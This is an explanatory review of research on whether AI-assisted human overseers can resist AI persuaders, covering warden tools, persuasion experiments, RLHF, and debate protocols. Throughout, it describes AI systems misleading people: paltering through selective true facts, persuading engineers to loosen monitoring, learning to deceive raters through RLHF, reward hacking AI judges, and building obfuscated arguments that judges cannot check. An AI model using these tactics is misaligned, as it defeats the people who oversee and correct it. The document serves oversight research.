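# Whether AI-assisted human overseers can keep pace with AI persuaders

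## What it would mean for an assisted overseer to keep pace

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe and decide. Many of the people they talk to must also judge them, for example by deciding whether a piece of advice is sound or whether a software agent should get the access it requests. One proposed protection is to give these people their own AI tools. It is an open question whether people with such tools can resist AI persuasion, and whether they still can as the persuaders improve.

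Suppose a manager must choose between two candidates for a post, Lind and Okafor. An AI consultant has read both files and recommends Lind. The manager says she leans towards Okafor, and within seconds the consultant gives four reasons why Lind is the better fit despite a thinner record. A second AI, which can see the whole exchange, privately tells the manager that the consultant has twice ignored Okafor's six years running a comparable team and that one of its four reasons has no basis in either file. The manager must choose before the conversation ends.

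Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this arrangement in scenarios that included a hiring decision. They call the second AI a warden. After each message from the consultant, the warden either sends the user a private warning or stays silent. It never communicates with the consultant and cannot block anything, so the user still makes the choice.

The consultant may be right that Lind is the better candidate. If so, the warden's note is a false alarm, a warning against sound advice. A manager who overrides sound advice unprompted makes the same kind of error. The conversation alone can't show whether the consultant is right.

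### Persuaders, overseers and manipulation

An AI persuader is an AI system whose messages push a person towards a belief or decision. It may do this because it was instructed to, for example if the company selling the consultant told it to favour certain candidates. It may also do it because training rewarded it for winning agreement, or because it acquired a goal that no one intended. The manager is an assisted overseer, a person who must judge an AI's claims or proposals and has AI tools to help.

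Persuasion includes good influence as well as bad. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist, which excludes coercion. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

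The boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into those that stress bypassing reason, those that stress trickery and those that stress pressure, and philosophers have not settled on one. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not count, because people notice them. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because one speaker often does both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good research on exercise and also shames the client's body.

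The most awkward case for an overseer is a persuader that tells no lies. The consultant could describe Lind's strengths at length and Okafor's in half a line. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and the manager could still hire the wrong person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, where the influence undermines a person's reasoning whatever the result, from outcome harm, where the person ends up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. A warden that watches for manipulative tactics looks for process harm, so it can work as designed and still fail to prevent a bad decision.

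### Countering during the conversation, auditing afterwards

AI tools can help an overseer at two different moments. Real-time countering is help that reaches the person during the conversation, before the decision. An audit checks the AI's claims or advice apart from the conversation, with time and sources of one's own. (Some protective schemes brief people on manipulative tactics in advance. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, set such briefings against warnings that arrive at the moment of the tactic, and only the warnings count as real-time countering.)

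An AI persuader can put ten factual claims into one message in a few seconds. If the manager needs two minutes to check each claim, that message takes twenty minutes, and the next one arrives as soon as the manager replies. This imbalance matters all the more because AI systems out-persuade human experts in text mainly by deploying more information faster, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They can also adjust their approach to each reply, as El-Sayed and colleagues note. A correction that comes three messages late has to change a belief the manager has already begun to build on. The protective tool must therefore run at roughly the persuader's speed, and its notes must be short enough to read mid-conversation. The manager mostly has to take such short, fast notes on trust.

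Time pressure matters much less in an audit than in a live conversation, and access to evidence matters more. An auditor who has only the transcript is relying on the persuader's selection of facts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this problem in consultancy, an experimental set-up in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, to a human judge. When humans played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The auditor therefore needs access to evidence that doesn't depend on the persuader, such as the original files, a former employer's telephone number, or another model with its own copy of the documents. An overseer with that access may find problems in an afternoon that nobody could have found during the conversation.

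An audit helps only while someone can still change the decision or limit the damage. The manager can withdraw a job offer, though doing so has drawbacks. A manager who gave an AI agent access to confidential files cannot recall what the agent has already sent elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits for research done by AI systems, therefore treats them as a complement to controls on the AI while it runs, with each reducing risk at a different stage. A person might do badly against a persuader live and very well with the files and a free day, so good performance at one task is weak evidence about the other.

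### Three standards of success

People who ask whether AI tools "help" an overseer can mean quite different things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, supply two of the terms. Augmentation means that the human-AI team does better than the human alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, write the conditions as inequalities. Let H be the human's unaided judgment, A the AI's judgment and F the final decision. Then:

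- augmentation holds if P(F is correct) > P(H is correct);
- synergy holds if, in addition, P(F is correct) > P(A is correct).

When there is a persuader, there are two AIs, and A has to be the protective tool. The comparison is between the assisted overseer and a setup in which the tool's verdict is the decision.

Unlike the first two conditions, a third standard, resistance, refers to the persuader. It requires the assisted person to judge well enough to keep the persuader's success rate low. This rate is the share of unsound recommendations that the person ends up accepting.

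An invented example shows how these differ. A manager receives 100 recommendations from an AI consultant. Only 50 are sound, but the consultant argues equally hard for all of them.

| Who decides | Unsound recommendations accepted (of 50) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 50) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| Tool alone | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| Manager with tool | 6 | 10 | 84 |

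With the tool, the manager makes 84 correct decisions instead of 65, so the team has augmentation by a wide margin. The consultant's success rate drops from 60 percent to 12 percent, so the team also has resistance on most readings of "low". The team does not have synergy, because the tool alone gets 90 decisions right.

The six lost decisions come from cases in which the manager and the tool disagree. Suppose the manager correctly overrules the tool 4 times and wrongly overrules it 10 times. In 5 of those 10 cases, the consultant talks the manager past a correct warning, and in the other 5 the manager rejects sound advice that the tool had cleared. The team then makes six fewer correct decisions than the tool would alone. In general, the team beats the tool exactly when the human corrects more of the tool's errors than the human adds, and a persuader works to increase the number added.

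Resistance alone is too easy to achieve, since a manager who rejects everything brings the consultant's success rate to zero but gets only 50 decisions out of 100 right, fewer than with no tool. Any figure for resistance should therefore be reported with the false alarms. How low the persuader's success rate needs to be also depends on the stakes and on how often the persuader can try. At 12 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 72 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). That may be tolerable for hiring, but not for access to a company's servers, where one success may be all the persuader needs.

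### If the tool judges better alone

Even if resistance is what protects people, a shortfall in synergy raises the question of whether to involve the manager in the table, whose participation reduces the number of correct decisions by six per hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that if a combined system does not beat both of its parts, one would ordinarily use the better part alone. The example is plausible, since *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports that human-AI teams on average beat the human but do worse than the better of the two.

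So the human's place in the decision needs some justification other than average accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a human in an automated process may fill, and only some of them concern getting the answer right. A human can give reasons that make a decision legitimate to the people it affects, answer for the decision, slow a process down, or serve as a backstop when the machine fails. The backstop role is especially important for persuasion, because the tool's score of 90 out of 100 was measured against past persuaders, and a new one may get past the tool in a way that a person would notice.

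Law can also supply a justification. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it, but the article sets no success rate for these tasks.

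These justifications depend on conditions that persuasion threatens. Crootof and colleagues argue that it can be legitimate to hold a human responsible for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Otherwise the person risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. A manager who had ten minutes and saw only the consultant's version of the evidence comes close to that description. The legitimacy argument is also weaker if the reasons the manager gives the rejected candidate are the consultant's, repeated in good faith. Accountability and legitimacy therefore cannot fully replace resistance, because both require a fair amount of it.

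### Keeping pace as a claim about a trend

All three standards describe one person, one tool and one persuader at one time, whereas "keeping pace" is a claim about what happens over time. It depends on the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the persuader is than the person, or than the tool that helps the person. The gap between the persuader and the person will almost certainly widen, since a manager in 2030 will read no faster than a manager in 2026. The gap between the persuader and the tool need not widen, because the tool can improve too, but this depends partly on which model the company chooses as the tool. A company may hesitate to let its newest model oversee a copy of itself, which could share the same flaws, and may prefer an older model that it understands better. If it uses the older model, the gap between the persuader and the tool will grow as well.

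*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the overseer's capability and that of the system being overseen. Researchers can apply the same approach to persuasion by measuring how often a persuader succeeds against assisted overseers as the capability gap between them widens. If that rate stays low and false alarms stay under control, the overseers are keeping pace. A single experiment measures the rate at only one gap, so it can't show whether overseers keep pace as the gap widens.

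The benefit of assistance can grow even as assisted people become easier to persuade. Suppose three successive persuaders win over 40, 60 and 80 percent of unassisted people, and 10, 25 and 40 percent of people who have the best tool available at the time. The tool's benefit grows from 30 to 35 to 40 percentage points. Someone who tracked only that figure would report steady progress, even though the persuaders' success rate against assisted people had quadrupled.

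AI developers have a special interest in that curve because they rely on human judgments to train, approve and correct AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that training often draws on human feedback. If raters reward convincing wrong answers, training makes such answers more likely. Later, people decide whether a system is safe to release, what permissions it gets and what to do when it misbehaves. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) goes through these decisions and points out that AI systems are likely to advise on decisions about their own control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists manipulation among the ways an AI system could evade oversight. Mistakes here can compound, because an engineer whom an AI persuades to loosen monitoring is less likely to notice the next mistake.

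## How persuasive AI systems are against skilled people

How much help overseers need depends on how persuasive AI systems already are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the largest direct measurement, comparing AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which the AI systems and human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

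### AI systems against laypeople, canvassers and debaters

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The software randomly assigned participants to an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

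The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were ordinary online survey workers. The selected laypeople were top performers from a three-week persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results.

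| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted views by about 13 points. Skill matters among humans, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the random laypeople did. But when the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, even the best reached only 9.9 points, four below the AI average. AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but it only fell from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

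The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were tiny, but the result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers to what people do with their money.

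Most of the attitude change did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on donations at that point. This fading matters a good deal for political campaigning, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, question whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the real world at all. The fading is less reassuring for oversight, because if an AI persuades an engineer to approve an access request, it matters little that she would have refused it months later.

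### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both ends. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with that AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript.

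After the eight-hour course, the debaters' messages were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. A longer course might do more, but practice can only help so much because people can't learn to type 300 words in a second.

The other attempt addressed that limit by slowing some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' pace. Before coaching, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and began its reply in under a second. The slowed AI wrote about 55 words every 92 seconds. It tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

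The slowed models kept all their knowledge and skill but lost about four points. This is the main evidence for the throughput explanation, that AI systems win because they can give a person more information in the time available. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings are also consistent with this explanation. Slowing the AI most reduced its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned. Ratings for whether they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood fell about half as much.

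UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in an earlier contest, in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also had the advantage of agreeing with people more often and giving more practical help, such as naming vegan brands.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggested in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that AI systems are more persuasive partly because they write with more conviction. The later experiments tested this by counting words that strengthen or soften a claim. The AI systems used fewer of both than the humans did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce their lead. At least for policy arguments with current models, throughput fits the evidence better than conviction does.

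The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which puts them at between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. So the debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, while the unrestricted AI won by making more claims. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so it does not show which mattered more.

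The AI made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. Even when slowed, it made one every 70 seconds, too fast for a manager who needs two minutes to check each one. A company that controls the interface could slow an AI adviser in the same way, and this would not depend on the overseer's judgment. But the adviser would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, who shifted views by nearly ten points.

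### Why this is not yet a test of assisted overseers

The debaters used the AI coaching tool beforehand and then argued without help. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could bring in AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Both rules made the comparison between humans and AI cleaner, but they also excluded the case of a human who has AI help during the debate.

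Published experiments in which people persuade with live AI help are hard to find, but the throughput result suggests what might happen in one. A debater who pasted in AI drafts unread could write as much as the AI does and would probably match it, since she would be doing little more than passing on its text. If she spent a minute and a half improving each draft, she would lose much of the speed that made the AI effective. She would beat the AI only if her edits added more persuasive force than the lost speed took away.

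The experiments provide even less evidence about how well people can resist persuasion. The participants had no protective tools and no particular reason to be on guard. Policy questions of this kind also have no established correct answers, so a person who moved 13 points towards a stance did not necessarily make a mistake. The results therefore cannot show how often a persuader gets people to accept unsound advice.

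Liu and colleagues come closer because they used questions with right answers. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a partner argued for one of two options on each question. The partner was either a person paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and was told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

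When Claude argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for human persuaders. When it argued for the right answer, they chose it 89 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent. Some participants would have picked the same answer without any persuasion, so these figures don't measure the effect of persuasion alone. Participants also weren't allowed to search the web or use AI tools, so the 46 percent is a rough baseline for unassisted people against a model that is now two years old. It doesn't show how a checking tool would have changed the result.

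Claude's influence also declined as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Some participants may have learned to discount a partner that was often wrong.

### How people respond to an AI that argues

People who argue back are harder to persuade, partly because each rebuttal makes them think of another reason for their own view. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI voiced less disagreement, using fewer words such as "but" and "however" and giving fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more open to persuasion.

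Tomaino and Jung's explanation for the AI's advantage is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a machine they think won't change its position. Three variations support this. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when they were told that the AI could be persuaded or when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message, since they could not argue back whether a person or an AI had written it.

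It is unclear how general the effect is. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, so a reluctance to argue with machines can hardly explain the AI's lead unless many of them guessed. The researchers who ran the contests suggest that people may also resist weakly because long, rapid messages leave them little opportunity to think of counterarguments.

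An overseer normally knows that the adviser is an AI. Telling overseers to argue with it would take almost no effort, and Tomaino's results suggest that this would make them harder to persuade. But arguing strengthens whatever view a person started with. A manager who initially preferred the wrong candidate would become more attached to that candidate and reject both sound and unsound advice more often.

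An MIT Sloan article describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers to a business problem by challenging it in the chat. The model defended its answers more intensely the harder they pushed. The article recommends that people check the output outside the chat and that companies use separate AI systems to judge it.

Experience with an AI system might make people more careful, but apparently only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants five conversations with an AI assistant about questions of science, logic and probability. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-wrong assistants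 21 percent of the time and the always-right ones 67 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistants persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right ones 38 percent of the time.

Participants in these experiments tended to start with high trust and lower it when they saw evidence of errors. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83 percent to 65 percent in the experiment that compared them. Many overseers' situations are closer to the condition without feedback. A manager never learns how a rejected candidate would have done, and an engineer may not find out for months whether a change to the monitoring was safe.

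Familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to be a reliable defence either. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) placed 407 people in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people are more inclined to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant does not tailor its arguments to them. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, although they did not trust it more. But this literacy was self-reported, and people who actually understand how these systems fail might behave differently.

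### Training that rewards convincing errors

Developers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters can only reward answers that look right to them, and those answers may be wrong.

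A hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters approve all 60 correct answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 70 approvals. After further training, the model still gets 60 right, but it argues more persuasively for its wrong answers, and the raters now approve 25 of them. Approvals rise to 85, so the model appears to its developer to have improved. Its accuracy hasn't changed, and the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 14 percent to 29 percent.

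Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that language models learn to mislead people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Later research, such as *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), cites their paper on this problem. *The Polite Liar* (2025) suggests one way it happens. Raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and they often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one. Training on their choices then produces a model that sounds confident by default.

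*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much language models' writing disregards the truth, before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of responses, a large increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracks also became more common. They include unverified claims, weasel words and paltering, which means using true statements to leave a false impression, as the hiring consultant could do to the manager. The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, about 4 percent for paltering and 10 percent for weasel words. These figures describe the text, not what readers came to believe.

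RLHF trains models to give replies that people approve of, and persuasion is a side effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what happens when developers optimize for persuasion directly. The study covered 19 models and 76,977 people in the UK. In one method, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

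On open-source models this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes reduced accuracy more. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy they tried, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16 percent across the study.

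The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models seem instead to run short of accurate claims as they make more of them. If so, a tool that removes false claims would make the conversation more accurate but might leave most of the persuasive effect.

The same study estimates that training a model with ten times more computing power adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, less than half the difference between those two versions of GPT-4o. The reward model also raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. So an AI persuader can improve sharply between two releases of the same product, and someone without a large laboratory's budget can build a strong one.

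The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), regards persuasion through facts as "good news for human reasonableness". He argues that if people change their views when they hear more evidence, then what anyone can persuade them of is ultimately limited by what can reasonably be claimed about the world.

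In the contests with expert humans, people mostly didn't discount bad evidence. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. But inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and with just as strong a feeling of having learned something. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

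## What theory says about a weaker judge with strong tools

However good an overseer's tools are, she still has to decide when to go against an AI's answer, and this gets harder as the AI improves. Take an AI that answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A person reviews each answer and can reverse it. She reverses wrong answers at a rate *s* and right answers at a rate *f*, so *f* is her rate of false alarms. Reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right, so the team's accuracy is:

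a(1 − f) + (1 − a)s

The first term covers the right answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers she corrects. As in the hiring example, the team beats the AI only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which now means:

s/f > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a human overseer corrects 60 percent of an AI's wrong answers and reverses 10 percent of its right ones. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, then out of 100 answers she corrects 18 and reverses 7, so the team gets 81 right. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, she corrects 3 and reverses 9.5, so the team gets 88.5 right, which is worse than the AI alone. She is just as good at spotting errors in the second case, but there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reverse.

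| AI accuracy (a) | Ratio s/f needed to beat the AI | Team accuracy if s = 0.6 and f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.885 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.897 |

Her ratio is 6, so she stops helping once the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. When the AI is right 99 percent of the time, even someone who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 99 to help. The manager in the earlier hiring example also falls short, with a ratio of 3.6 when she needed 9. She corrected 4 of the tool's 10 errors and overruled 10 of its 90 right verdicts.

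A person can meet a high threshold by overriding the AI only when she is almost sure it is wrong. She might then catch 20 percent of its errors and spoil 0.5 percent of its right answers, a ratio of 40, which is more than enough if the AI is 95 percent accurate. The threshold also falls when missed errors do more harm than needless overrides. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm, the required ratio becomes a/(k(1 − a)). With k = 20 and an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the required ratio drops from 99 to about 5, so the person with a ratio of 6 is worth keeping. An engineer who reviews requests for server access is in roughly this position.

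### Combining two opinions

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for combining the person's opinion with the AI's will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. They assumed that each party gives a probability for each case, and that the rule turns the two probabilities into one decision. They also assumed that each party is calibrated, so that of the cases it rates at 80 percent, 80 percent turn out to be "yes".

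An invented case shows how this can happen. A person and an AI screen the same 40 job applicants, and whoever is more confident decides. For the first 20, the AI gives every applicant an 80 percent chance of being suitable, and 16 of them are. The person gives 4 of the 20 a 25 percent chance, and 1 of the 4 is suitable. She gives the other 16 a 94 percent chance, and 15 are suitable. They disagree only about the 4, and there the AI decides, because it is 80 percent sure of a yes and she is only 75 percent sure of a no. The team therefore gets 3 of those 4 wrong. For the remaining 20 applicants, the person and the AI swap roles. The team gets 32 of the 40 right, while either party alone would have got 34.

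The AI's estimate of 80 percent was accurate on average, but the true figure was 25 percent in cases where the person disagreed. Neither the AI nor the person could have inferred this from their own confidence.

The theorem allows one exception, in which a party who is completely certain can safely overrule the other. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other correct only obvious mistakes. The correcting party is the rare overrider from the previous calculation, except that the guarantee requires complete certainty, and 95 percent confidence isn't enough.

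They also identify two conditions under which other ways of combining opinions succeed. One is that the parties' errors are independent. The other is that someone has data on how the parties' answers jointly relate to the truth, such as a record showing that the AI's estimates of 80 percent are unreliable when the person disagrees. A company could collect such a record for an ordinary AI adviser, but it would be much less useful against a persuader that changes its tactics.

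### When the errors are chosen to deceive

In the override formula, *s* is an average over the errors the AI happens to make. If half of them are false statements, of which the person catches 90 percent, and half are misleading omissions, of which she catches 30 percent, then *s* is 60 percent. A persuader that uses only omissions cuts *s* to 30 percent. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, the team's accuracy then falls from 81 percent to 72 percent, only two points better than the AI alone. Tests on accidental errors will therefore overstate how well an overseer will do against a persuader.

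The calibration assumption also fails, because a persuader can express whatever degree of confidence works best on the listener and may sound most certain when its case is weakest.

Training can also put an AI in this position without any intent to deceive, as in the earlier example with human raters, and the same can happen when the judge is an AI. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes models trained on mathematics with rewards from an AI judge. Convincing the judge was often easier than solving the problem, and training a single model on those rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task well. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts without a reference answer.

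### How an opponent could help the judge

The main reason for optimism is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a huge amount of computing, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this, where every "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check quickly.

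The answers to many questions have no known short proof. Proving that White can force a win from some position in a board game, for example, requires showing a reply to every possible defence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the judge through debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. If White can force a win, the AI arguing for White can answer whatever defence its opponent chooses, and the judge only has to follow one line of play.

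"AI Safety via Debate" showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single debater, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, which computer scientists believe is a far smaller class.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two AIs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, competition between the AIs raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 percent to 88.9 percent. The AIs could not invent pixels, so they had less room to deceive the judge than debaters have in most arguments.

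Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how an exchange about software might go. One AI proposes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, where the code calls a library (a package of ready-made code), and says the library doesn't behave as claimed. The first AI points to the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. The human judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

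If the opponent in a debate can find the one claim that matters, the judge has to check only that claim, whether the persuader made 4 claims or 37. This could remove much of the advantage that AI persuaders get from making many claims quickly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) puts this idea in mathematical form by counting how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. It shows that the number can be very small even for complex problems.

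A judge still has to be good enough to use strong tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an argument by Irving and Askell that debate is useful only for judges above some minimum level of ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates, all about logic puzzles, that an AI judge had decided incorrectly. The judge's logical errors caused eleven of the failures, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw.

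### Obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues' result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in a false argument. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

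In their simplest illustration, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor, has prime factors. The honest debater says yes and cites a mathematical test. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and splits the claim into two parts: there is no prime factor smaller than X, and there is none larger. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

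Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and the test is easy. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. One debater told the judge that a long argument was probably sound, and the other said it probably contained a mistake. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds the error only 2 percent of the time.

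One reply is to make debaters write out every step in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, for the software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. That would give up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

The prover-estimator debate protocol changes which AI has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover can't find a faulty probability, the estimator wins.

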